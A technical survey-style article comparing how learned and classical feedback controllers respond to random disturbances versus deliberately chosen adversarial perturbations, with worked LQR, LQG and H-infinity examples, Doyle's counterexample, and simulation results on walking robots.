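# Natural disturbances and deliberate attacks on learned controllers: how safety and security are linked, and where they part

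## Safety, security and the kinds of disturbance a learned controller meets

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical system, such as a robot or an aircraft, using a rule learned in training instead of one written by an engineer. Wind, sensor error or slippery ground can disturb it by accident, and an attacker can deliberately choose an input that makes it fail. Safety engineering developed around accidents and security engineering around attacks, and the two professions have kept separate standards, methods and vocabularies. If both kinds of failure in a learned controller come from the same weakness, tests and training aimed at one should also help with the other; otherwise, engineers have to address each separately.

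### A robot that keeps its balance

A learned controller might have to keep a two-wheeled robot upright. Fifty times a second, a sensor reports how far the body leans and how fast the lean is changing, and the controller sets the torque, or turning force, of the wheel motors. The rule that turns readings into torques is called the policy, usually written $\pi$. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the state, which is the actual condition of the world, from the observation, which is what the sensors report of it. The policy receives only the observation, so if the body leans two degrees but the sensor reports five, the motors apply the torque for a five-degree lean.

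In reinforcement learning no engineer specifies the policy. The robot, or more often a simulation of it, tries actions and collects a reward, a number that measures success: one point for every step upright, say, and nothing after a fall. A training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

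$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a point of reward received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers that are set by training on whatever situations happened to come up. The network still produces a torque in a situation unlike any of these, but its training gives no assurance that the torque is suitable.

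The policy and the robot form a closed loop. The torque changes the lean, which changes the next reading and therefore the next torque. A wrong torque leaves the robot leaning further when the policy makes its next decision, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph does not affect the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the run as what separates attacks on controllers from attacks on systems that learn from labelled examples. Feedback can also help the robot recover. A good balancing policy corrects the error of the previous step, so the effect of one bad reading may disappear within a fraction of a second.

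### Where a disturbance gets in

An adversarial perturbation is a change in readings, forces or conditions that a person or an algorithm selected because it makes the policy fail. A natural disturbance is a change of the same kind that nobody selected for that purpose. Both can enter the control loop at the same four points.

| Entry point | Natural disturbance | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
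| Readings | Noise, drift or delay in the tilt sensor | False tilt values sent to the policy |
| Commands | An operator's jerky hand on the joystick | A series of speed commands picked to topple the robot |
| Actions | A worn motor that gives less torque than ordered | Torque orders altered on their way to the motor |
| Physical system | A gust, a wet floor, a heavier load | A push timed to the robot's lean |

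*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test suite of more than sixty simulated tasks that includes three of these. The software can replace the true state with a false one before the policy receives it, replace the chosen action before the motors execute it, or change the simulated world: its gravity, wind and friction, or the robot's mass and torso length. Commands have their own row because a robot that takes instructions about speed and direction receives them as ordinary input, and a strange sequence of instructions can make it fall even when every sensor is working correctly.

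Where a disturbance enters the system affects what a failure reveals about the policy. False sensor readings leave the robot's mechanics intact, so if the robot falls, the policy's response to those readings caused the fall. But a hard enough push will overturn the robot whatever the motors do, so that fall is not evidence against the policy.

Attackers can also interfere with training. *The Faults in Our π∗s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) lists as targets the reward signal and the experience memory, a stored record of past steps from which many algorithms learn. An attacker who corrupts either can damage the policy before it encounters a gust.

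### What engineers mean by safety and security

Engineers define safety in terms of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014) defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A safe robot may therefore still fall sometimes, provided that its falls are rare and mild enough for the place where it works. IEC's *Security aspects* (2023), a companion guide for writers of electrical standards, defines security as the condition that results when protective measures keep a system inviolable from hostile acts or influences. It uses the same definition of risk but warns that statistics often cannot supply the probability of a security risk as they can for a safety hazard. Past gusts are a fair guide to future ones, but past attacks are a poorer guide because attackers change their methods.

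Safety and security are usually distinguished by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) summarises the engineering tradition this way, with safety covering unintentional harm and security covering intentional harm. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish them by what needs protection. Safety keeps a system from harming its surroundings, while security keeps malicious outsiders from harming or exploiting the system. A single event can involve both. If someone feeds a robot false tilt values and it falls on a bystander, the false input is a security breach and the injury is a safety matter. Qi and colleagues describe this chain in general terms and conclude that safety often requires security.

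Some system-safety engineers consider intent irrelevant. A mechanical stop that keeps the wheels below a dangerous speed works whether the command to go faster came from a faulty sensor or an intruder, and an analyst can list the intruder as one more possible cause. This is a good argument for devices that block the dangerous state itself. It is weaker for a learned policy, because the policy's reliability depends on how closely the situations it meets resemble those it trained on, and an intruder can influence which situations it meets.

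Behzadan and Munir argued that safety and security in reinforcement learning overlap but should be treated separately, because security needs a different approach. They describe safe reinforcement learning as ensuring that an agent does not learn behaviour that violates a set criterion, such as avoiding collisions. Security concerns an adversary who deliberately tries to compromise the system. By tampering with sensor input, such an adversary can force even a vehicle with a provably safe policy into collisions.

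Part of that separation is hard to dispute, since an attacker may copy a policy just by watching it work, which no natural disturbance does. For failures of control, the collision example is weaker evidence of a separation than it seems. A safety proof rests on assumptions, usually including a limit on how far sensor readings can be from the true values. Tampering and severe sensor faults can both invalidate the proof by breaking that assumption. The two cases differ in how probable the false readings are and whether someone is choosing them.

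### Average performance and worst performance

The difference becomes exact once it is written as two objectives. Let $\delta$ stand for a whole sequence of disturbances, for instance every sensor error in a one-minute run, and let $G(\pi,\delta)$ be the return that policy $\pi$ collects when it meets that sequence. The average-case objective is

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\,[\,G(\pi,\delta)\,],$$

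the mean return when disturbances come from a probability distribution $p$. The worst-case objective is

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\delta \in \Delta} G(\pi,\delta),$$

the lowest return over all the disturbances in a set $\Delta$. What belongs to $\Delta$ depends on the perturbation budget, the stated limit on how large a disturbance may be: at most 3 degrees of tilt error at any step, or at most 100 newtons of push. A budget can limit frequency too. Behzadan and Munir give the example of an attacker on a camera-driven policy who may alter only a certain number of pixels in a frame, and only one frame in every so many.

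Suppose the robot earns one point per step, without discounting, for a total of 3,000 points in a normal minute. Under one disturbance sequence in a million, it falls immediately and earns nothing. Its average score is then 2,999.997 points, but its worst-case score is zero. The worst-case score does not depend on how likely each sequence is, so a sequence expected once in a thousand years counts as much as one that occurs every day.

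If every disturbance that $p$ can produce lies inside $\Delta$, the average score cannot be lower than the minimum, so a good worst-case score guarantees a good average. A good average gives no such guarantee about the worst case. The guarantee also applies only within the budget, so a policy that withstands every possible pattern of 3-degree errors may still fail under an ordinary 5-degree error.

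Qi and colleagues associate probabilistic modelling with safety and worst-case modelling with security, arguing that accidents follow fairly stable patterns while an attacker targets the weakest point. This is a fair description of usual practice, but safety engineers also study worst cases when a single failure would be intolerable.

### What an attacker adds to nature

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", on which a program has to survive random faults, with "Satan's computer", on which an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way, at the worst time, again and again. He takes the second phrase from a paper by Anderson and Roger Needham. Against a controller, such an adversary can select the disturbance, react to what the controller does, and repeat the attack.

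An attacker can do more harm than random noise with errors of the same size, by choosing their direction. If the tilt sensor errs by one degree at every step, forwards or backwards with equal chance, most of the errors cancel over twenty steps, which take less than half a second. All twenty point the same way only about once in 524,000 such stretches. An attacker limited to errors of the same size can set all twenty the same way. Natural errors don't always cancel, however. A sensor that has slipped on its mount errs in one direction all day, and a test that uses only independent random noise will miss both this fault and the attack.

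An attacker can react to the robot's state. A gust arrives regardless of how the robot is standing, while a person who can see the robot may wait until it leans and then push it in that direction. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to a one-in-a-million failure can also trigger it every time. A tester running random one-minute trials around the clock would need about 694 days to complete a million.

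How much of this an attacker can do depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker can see, change and compute. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides it into the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning in much the same way. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows enough about the policy to compute damaging inputs directly. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and has to work from observation or a substitute model. Even an attacker who knows exactly which false tilt readings would do damage can't use them if they can only push the robot.

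### Adversaries without an attacker

In research papers, "adversarial" often refers to an optimisation program that testers run against their own system. Gu and colleagues offer their adversarial mode both for deliberate attacks and for safety work that has to cover the worst case within a set. Any algorithm can serve as the adversary in their suite, including a large language model they supply, which receives the task, the current state and the reward and returns a false state. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defence against a real attacker and measurement of worst-case robustness as separate motives that call for separate tests. For example, a study of how to protect a particular spam filter from someone without direct access to the model will look very different from a study of the worst that can happen to a self-driving car's vision.

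Engineers who validate vehicles and aircraft run similar searches under other names. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses "falsification" to mean searching for any disturbance sequence that makes a system violate its specification. It treats finding the most likely such sequence and estimating the overall probability of failure as separate tasks, and none of the three definitions involves an attacker.

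A successful search therefore shows that some disturbance within the budget makes the controller fail. It does not show how often that disturbance would occur by chance, or whether anyone could produce it on purpose. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, needs separate evidence on both points. An unsuccessful search shows less, because a better algorithm might have found a failure.

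### Three questions about the link

Failures under natural disturbance and failures under attack may have the same cause. If they do, some measurable property of the control loop, such as the speed at which a small error grows, should explain a robot's falls under both random noise and attack, and correcting that property should reduce both. The causes may also differ. The robot might slip on wet floors because its training never included low friction, but fall when given false readings because its network overreacts to one peculiar pattern that noise almost never produces. Training on wet floors would then not fix the overreaction.

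**Does good behaviour under random disturbance predict good behaviour under attack?** Suppose a manufacturer ranks ten balancing policies by how often they fall under random pushes. If the answer is yes, the ranking will stay roughly the same when an optimiser chooses pushes of the same size. If the answer is no, policies that tied in the random test will differ widely under the optimiser's pushes, or the order will reverse. Both outcomes are possible because a policy's average performance doesn't determine its worst-case performance, so only measurement can answer the question.

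**Does training against random disturbances protect against adversarial ones, and vice versa?** Domain randomisation trains a policy in simulations whose physics, noise and pushes vary at random. Adversarial training uses disturbances optimised to make the policy perform badly. Protection transfers if a policy trained in one of these ways also improves on disturbances it did not train on, without performing worse elsewhere. The usual comparison of the two methods can mislead because it changes both where the disturbance enters and who or what selects it. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes adversarial training as applying forces or altering actions, and domain randomisation as changing environment parameters such as mass. A clean test of transfer would keep the entry point and the disturbance budget fixed and change only the selection.

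## Linear controllers: what random and worst-case disturbances do to the same feedback loop

In a linear feedback loop, where every effect is proportional to its cause, an engineer can calculate exactly how much more damage a chosen disturbance does than a random one of the same size. For the simplest loop, the calculation takes a few lines of algebra.

### A loop with one number

Let $x(t)$ be the lean of the balancing robot at step $t$, measured from upright. Suppose that the robot's mechanics and the policy's correction together leave a fraction $a$ of any lean at the next step, and that a disturbance $w(t)$ adds to it:

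$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + w(t).$$

The number $a$ describes the loop after feedback. If the robot's lean would grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step without the motors, and the motors subtract 0.3 of the lean, then $a$ is 0.9. A lean dies away when $a$ lies between −1 and 1, and more slowly as $a$ approaches 1. Every $w(t)$ is either +1 or −1, so the budget is one unit per step whether the signs are random or worst-case.

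Suppose first that a fair coin picks them. The new sign then has nothing to do with the present lean, so the cross term in the square averages to zero and the long-run mean square $v$ satisfies $v = a^2 v + 1$. The standard deviation of the lean is therefore

$$\sqrt{v} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}.$$

An adversary does better by choosing +1 at every step. For positive $a$, each past disturbance still contributes to the lean with a positive weight, so equal signs never cancel and the lean approaches

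$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

Dividing the adversary's result by the random one, and writing $1-a^2$ as $(1-a)(1+a)$, gives the ratio

$$\frac{1/(1-a)}{1/\sqrt{1-a^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+a}{1-a}}.$$

| $a$ | Standard deviation, random signs | Lean, adversary's signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 10 | 4.36 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 100 | 14.1 |

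The adversary holds the lean at its limit permanently, so both columns give a root-mean-square size and the comparison is like for like.

Both columns depend on a single property of the loop, $a$. Lowering $a$ reduces the damage from both random and chosen signs, so here the two kinds of failure have the same cause. The worst-case lean equals $(1+a)$ times the variance under random signs. Near instability, this is roughly twice the square of the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation cuts the worst case to about a quarter.

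The table also shows the gap widening as the loop nears instability. When $a$ is 0.99, disturbances from a hundred steps ago still matter, so the adversary can combine many more pushes in the same direction. Long random tests will not expose the difference. With $a$ at 0.9 and the robot starting upright, the lean can pass 9 within 22 steps only if all 22 signs agree, which happens about once in 2.1 million tries. With $a$ at 0.99, the lean can pass 90 within 230 steps only if all 230 signs agree, which has a chance below one in $10^{68}$.

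### Where random tests mislead

The two columns agree only because the loops differ in nothing but $a$. Real designs also differ in how strongly a disturbance acts on them. Multiplying $w(t)$ by a strength $b$ changes the random spread to $b/\sqrt{1-a^2}$ and the worst case to $b/(1-a)$. A slow-recovering loop with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 1$ has a spread of 2.29 and a worst case of 10. A loop that recovers in one step but is affected three times as strongly by each disturbance, with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, has a spread of 3 and a worst case of 3. The slow loop does better in random testing, but an adversary can do more than three times as much damage to it.

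Natural disturbances can also persist in one direction, like the error of a slipped tilt sensor. Suppose that the wind keeps its direction from one step to the next 95% of the time, so that gusts last twenty steps on average. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one sign and the next, here 0.9, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+a\rho}{(1-a^2)(1-a\rho)}}.$$

For $a = 0.9$ this is 7.08, about 70% of what the adversary achieves. With $\rho = 1$ the wind never changes direction, and the formula reduces to the adversary's $1/(1-a)$. The loop's response depends on the pattern of the disturbance, not on whether anyone intended it. An adversary can reliably produce the harmful pattern, but whether nature does depends on where the robot works.

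### Control that is optimal on average

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the classical method for the average case. The engineer writes a linear model of the physical system, describes the disturbances and sensor errors as Gaussian noise, and chooses a quantity to minimize. This is usually the long-run average of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, and $Q$ and $R$ are weights that trade accuracy against effort. In the resulting controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state by combining noisy sensor readings with the model's prediction, and a fixed matrix of gains turns the estimate into a command. If the model is correct, no other controller achieves a lower average.

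A simpler version, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), applies when sensors measure the whole state exactly, so no filter is needed. In the mid-1970s, researchers at MIT proved that an LQR loop stays stable even if each command acts half as strongly as the model assumes, or many times more strongly.

Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, their introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, recall a classified design study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine. In simulations that included the vessel's nonlinear behaviour and moderately rough seas, but no attacker, the controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. Safonov and Fan also describe a disappointing LQG study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft, and blame both results on neglect of stability margins, the amount of model error that a loop can tolerate. The evidence for the submarine is second-hand, since it rests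 on remarks by Michael Athans, a consultant to the study, and the diagnosis came after the event. The aircraft study, however, was public, and its conclusion conceded weaknesses in the theory.

### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle, then working for Honeywell, settled whether LQG loops have any guaranteed margin. The entire abstract of Doyle (1978), *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." His proof is an example with two states:

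$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v.$$

The dots denote rates of change. Both states grow without control, and the command $u$ acts directly only on $x_2$. The sensor measures only $x_1$, with noise $v$ of intensity 1. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$. The cost is the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ puts more weight on accuracy.

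The optimal command is $-f$ times the sum of the two estimated states, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by $d$ times the difference between the actual and predicted reading, where

$$f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now let the actuator be slightly stronger or weaker than the model, so that it delivers $m u$ instead of $u$, while the filter still assumes $m = 1$. The gain margin is the range of $m$ over which the loop stays stable. One necessary condition for stability is that $1 + (1-m)\,df$ be positive, or

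$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

With $q$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, $f$ and $d$ are each about 4.24, and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% too strong or about 8% too weak. The margin for excess actuator strength is 0.67% when both weights are 100, and less than 0.01% when they are 10,000. No choice of positive weights raises it above 1/16, or 6.25%. If sensors reported both states, the same system with $q = 1$ would stay stable under any increase in actuator strength and under a fall to 47% of the nominal value.

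The actuator error does damage because it adds a disturbance, $(m-1)u$, that is always proportional to the controller's own command, whereas LQG is optimal against noise that does not depend on what the controller does. In this respect, a slightly wrong motor constant is more like an adversary who reacts to the loop than a gust of wind, even though no one chose it. Random tests on the nominal model would not reveal the problem, because the controller is optimal under that model.

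Doyle's example disproves a general guarantee, but it does not show that every LQG loop is fragile. The example depends in part on one disturbance acting on both states. If the noise enters only where the command does, raising the assumed noise intensity to a million increases the upward margin to about a factor of six. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design.

### Control designed for the worst case

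H-infinity ($H_\infty$) control replaces the average over random disturbances with a maximum over all disturbances within a power limit. The designer seeks the controller that minimizes the largest possible ratio of output power to disturbance power. The name comes from a space of functions that George Zames brought into control theory in 1981, as Safonov and Fan recount.

The same ratio determines how much model error the loop can tolerate. In the scalar loop with $a = 0.99$, the largest amplification is 100. A disturbance that reacts to the lean needs to be only $w = 0.01x$ to turn 0.99 into 1, and the robot then never recovers. The tolerance, 1/100, is the reciprocal of the amplification. By the small-gain theorem, larger systems also stay stable as long as the loop's worst amplification multiplied by the size of the model error is below one. Worst-case design therefore protects against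 natural model errors of the kind in Doyle's example.

A robot that keeps its lean until the motors act shows the difference between the two designs. Its equation is $x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)$, the policy is $u = -kx$, and the penalty at each step is $x^2 + u^2$. With this feedback, $x(t+1) = ax(t) + w(t)$, where $a = 1-k$. The table gives the long-run average penalty per step when $w$ is independently +1 or −1 at random at each step, and under the worst disturbance of the same average power.

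| Gain $k$ | Remaining $a$ | Cost, random signs | Cost, worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best average) | 0.382 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1 (best worst case) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The $H_\infty$ gain raises the average cost under random disturbances by 24% and cuts the worst case by 45%. The intermediate gain raises the average cost by 5.6% and cuts the worst case by 29%. The average cost is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small change of gain can give some protection while hardly raising it.

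### What protection costs in ordinary performance

Larger systems pay very different prices. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, analyse the price with an objective that contains both kinds of disturbance. The state follows $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t$, where $w_t$ is random noise and an adversary picks $\delta_t$ from everything that has happened so far. The controller minimises

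$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\sum\|\delta_t\|^2 \le T\varepsilon}\;\sum_t x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t\Big].$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits the adversary's average power, so the adversary can use less power at some steps and more at others. Setting $\delta$ to zero recovers LQR, and removing the random noise recovers the $H_\infty$ problem.

To solve this problem, Lee and colleagues first replace the limit on disturbance power with a penalty of $\gamma^2$ per unit of power, and then search for the penalty at which the adversary uses exactly $\varepsilon$. For each penalty, solving one matrix equation gives both the best linear controller and the best attack. The attack is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state that the loop would otherwise reach at the next step, so the adversary exploits motion already under way, as in the scalar loop.

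The price of protection is the extra average cost that the robust controller incurs when only random noise is present. For a weak enough adversary, which means a large enough $\gamma$, Lee and colleagues prove that this extra cost lies between two bounds. Leaving out the other properties of the system, these scale as

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu},$$

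where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise. The quantity $\nu$ measures controllability, meaning how far the commands can move the state in the direction where they have least effect. It is the smallest singular value of the controllability Gramian, a matrix that adds up the effects of commands over several steps. The quantity $\eta$ is a corresponding measure for disturbances: how far they can move the ordinary LQR loop in the direction where they have most effect. Protection is cheap when the motors can act well in every direction, and it has an unavoidable price when disturbances have an easy route into the loop.

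Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a two-state system in which the command reaches the first state only through its coupling to the second. As they weakened the coupling, the ordinary and adversarial costs both rose, and so did the distance between the average-case and robust controllers.

Poor sensing has a similar effect. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extend the analysis to systems with incomplete and noisy readings, and in their simulations poor sensing and poor controllability compound each other. For a single state with $a$ as its dynamics, $c$ as the sensor's sensitivity and $L$ as the filter's correction, the bounds contain the factor

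$$\frac{1}{1-(a+Lc)^2}.$$

This is the variance formula of the scalar loop, with $a+Lc$ as the fraction of the estimation error that remains after each step. The performance lost to protection therefore also grows as the filter's own loop approaches instability. The bounds are more useful for predicting such trends than for estimating the actual loss. In a numerical test, the lower bound followed the true loss closely, while the upper bound exceeded it by several orders of magnitude.

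LQR keeps its advantage only as long as the model and its noise assumptions are right. In 2022 Lee and colleagues simulated a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitching and forward motion with several controllers. LQR did best under independent Gaussian noise, with the mixed design close behind. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the mixed design beat both LQR and the pure $H_\infty$ controller. It also did best against a worst-case disturbance. A drifting mean is a natural disturbance, but it pushes in the same direction for many steps, like the persistent gusts in the scalar loop.

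Lee and colleagues also simulated balancing a pole on a cart. They designed controllers from a linear approximation and ran them on the nonlinear equations, with a camera that tracked one point on the pole. The only disturbance was small random noise in the command. The robust controller still had a clearly lower cost than LQG for all three camera points, and its advantage grew as the tracked point moved down the pole, where its position gives less information about the pole's angle. Designing against an adversary improved performance under random noise because it also accounted for error in the linear model. This result comes from one simulated system with one set of parameters, but it has the same explanation as Doyle's example.

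### Learned and classical controllers on the same tasks

Neural-network policies are nonlinear, so the exact formulas do not apply to them. In some nonlinear loops, tiny errors grow exponentially, and a policy that acts on images gives an attacker thousands of numbers to alter at each step. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) compares learned and classical controllers on five simulated tasks: two synthetic systems, a pole on a cart, a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, and a small electricity grid.

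Their robust policies start from a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. A neural network proposes an action. A final layer then replaces it, if necessary, with the nearest action for which

$$\dot{V} \le -\alpha V$$

holds under every disturbance within a stated bound, where $\alpha$ is a chosen rate of decay. Since $V$ must keep falling, the system returns to rest whatever the network proposed. The bound on the disturbance depends on the state, and in some tasks, including the cart-pole and one of the synthetic systems, also on the action, so it can cover errors in the model as well as outside forces.

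Each cell below gives the average loss over 50 runs (lower is better), first under the original dynamics and then under a disturbance optimised against that controller within the same bound. MBP is a network trained by planning with the true dynamics, and PPO is one trained by a common reinforcement learning algorithm. RARL trains a policy against a learned adversary, without a proof of stability. Robust MPC recomputes a provably stable linear controller as the state changes.

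| Controller | Synthetic, bound set by state | Synthetic, bound set by state and action | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Microgrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 373 / unstable | 278 / unstable | 36.3 / unstable | 5.4 / unstable | 4.59 / unstable |
| MBP | 16 / unstable | 15 / unstable | 3.6 / unstable | 2.5 / 545.7 | 0.60 / unstable |
| PPO | 21 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 0.61 / unstable |
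| RARL | 27 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 8.3 / 41.2 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 0.67 / 2.17 |
| Robust LQR | 253 / 1009 | 199 / 1900 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 0.73 / 0.99 |
| Robust MPC | 253 / 873 | 199 / 1667 | 10.2 / 47.8 | 13.8 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.92 |
| Robust MBP | 69 / 1111 | 69 / 1855 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 0.61 / 7.68 |
| Robust PPO | 33 / 2321 | 80 / 1669 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

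A controller's ordinary performance was a poor guide to its performance under attack. The plain MBP network had the lowest ordinary loss on every task, but the optimised disturbance made it unstable on four of them and raised its loss more than two-hundredfold on the quadrotor. Plain LQR had the highest ordinary loss on four tasks, and it also went unstable under attack, on all five.

The policies with a stability proof stayed stable, apart from one failure of Robust MPC that Donti and colleagues attribute to numerical problems in the solver. The proof guarantees that the system returns to rest, but it does not establish how much loss the system incurs on the way. On the microgrid, Robust PPO matched the plain network under ordinary conditions, but the attack raised its loss to 8.91, compared with 0.99 for Robust LQR.

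The guarantee's effect on ordinary loss depended on the training method. Compared with plain PPO, Robust PPO had a 57% higher ordinary loss on the first synthetic system, 17% on the cart-pole and 8% on the quadrotor, with no increase on the other two tasks. For MBP, the guarantee multiplied the ordinary loss by 2.7 to 4.6 on every task except the microgrid. Robust LQR had a lower ordinary loss than plain LQR on every task except the quadrotor. This resembles the pole-balancing result, because the original dynamics already contain disturbances that plain LQR's model omits. Designing for the worst case can improve ordinary performance when the ordinary model is incomplete.

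### Attack and disturbance in one design

Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, design a learned controller against false-data attacks and disturbances at the same time. Their system is

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)(u + a) + d,$$

where $a$ now stands for false data that an attacker adds to the command $u$, and $d$ for an outside disturbance. The controller learns without a model of $f$, the system's motion when no command acts on it, but it needs to know $g$, the effect of commands on the state.

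Vu and Doan treat the problem as a game in which the controller minimises a cost while the attack and the disturbance both maximise it, each paying a price for its own power. If $V(x)$ is the resulting cost from state $x$ onwards, the worst attack and the worst disturbance are

$$a^* = \frac{1}{2\gamma_a^2}\,T^{-1} g(x)^\top \nabla V, \qquad d^* = \frac{1}{2\gamma_d^2}\,S^{-1} \nabla V,$$

where $T$, $S$ and the two $\gamma$s set the prices. Both push the state in directions that increase the same function $V$. They differ only in their prices and in where they enter, since the attack has to pass through the actuators. The equations contain nothing that corresponds to intent, so one learned estimate of $V$ is enough to prepare for both.

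The state and the learning error are guaranteed to settle into a neighbourhood of their targets within a time limit that does not depend on their starting values. A stronger attack or disturbance enlarges that neighbourhood, so a return to exact balance is not guaranteed.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions. The false data must be added to the command after the controller has limited the command's size. If the physical actuator clips their sum, the game changes and the solution no longer applies. Both signals must have bounded size and finite total energy, which formally excludes an offset that never stops, such as the adversary's constant push in the scalar loop. The data stored during learning must be varied enough to determine the estimate of $V$. The state must stay inside a region that the engineer fixes in advance, which Vu and Doan assume rather than prove. Finally, the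 controller must work from the true state, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who falsifies the sensor readings instead of the commands.

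## Simulated walking robots: small errors that grow exponentially

In a stable linear control loop, an error shrinks by the same fraction at every time step. Legged robots are nonlinear, partly because their feet repeatedly strike and leave the ground, and their control loops can enlarge a tiny error at every time step while the robot keeps walking. If this growth makes robots fall, accidents and attacks have a common cause, because a sensor fault or an attacker only has to introduce the tiny error.

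### How fast two runs separate

Suppose that two copies of a robot start in almost the same state under the same policy, and let $d_t$ be the distance between their states after $t$ steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average growth rate of a vanishingly small difference:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{d_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

The difference therefore changes roughly as $d_0 e^{\lambda_1 t}$. In the linear loop that keeps a fraction $a$ of any lean, the exponent $\lambda_1$ is $\ln|a|$, or about −0.105 per step when $a$ is 0.9. The two runs converge if the exponent is negative and separate if it is positive.

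A state with 18 dimensions has 18 exponents. Running the loop stretches a small ball of starting states into an ellipsoid. Each exponent gives the growth rate of one axis, and their sum gives the growth rate of the volume. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, the loop is chaotic, meaning that neighbouring runs separate exponentially but all stay within a bounded region. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) point out in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that chaos is deterministic. Two runs from exactly the same state therefore never separate.

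Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained policies in simulation. From each starting state, they followed one perturbation of length $10^{-4}$ for every dimension of the state. Every ten steps, they recorded how much each perturbation had grown and shrank it back to its original length, because growth would otherwise appear to stop once the runs had spread across the bounded region. They also made the perturbations perpendicular again to keep them from all turning towards the fastest-growing direction. They averaged the logarithms of the growth over 1,000 steps and 20 starting states.

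### Seven tasks and three training algorithms

Young and Pugeault used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems. Three of the tasks are steering a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. In the other four, a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs, or a two-legged "cheetah" runs. The researchers trained policies with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3, which learn from stored experience, and with Dreamer V3, which learns a predictive model of the system and trains the policy on that model's predictions.

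Without motor commands, all seven systems had a maximal exponent of zero. On the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so small errors died out, while Dreamer produced slightly positive ones, between 0.015 and 0.033. Every algorithm produced chaos on all the walker and cheetah tasks.

The zero for uncontrolled systems does not prove that neural networks create the instability, because a limp walker lies on the ground, where small errors have little effect, while a trained one spends its time upright, where they matter much more. In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov*, Shah, Chung and colleagues (2026) distinguish between how errors grow along a robot's path when the policy doesn't respond to them and how they grow when it does. When they trained agents only to maximise the first kind of growth, simulated pendulums with up to three links swung themselves almost fully upright. Standing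 is therefore precarious under any controller. The positive exponents show that the trained policies fail to cancel this natural growth, and the policies may also add to it. A robot that walks equally well under a conventional controller would be a better comparison than a limp one.

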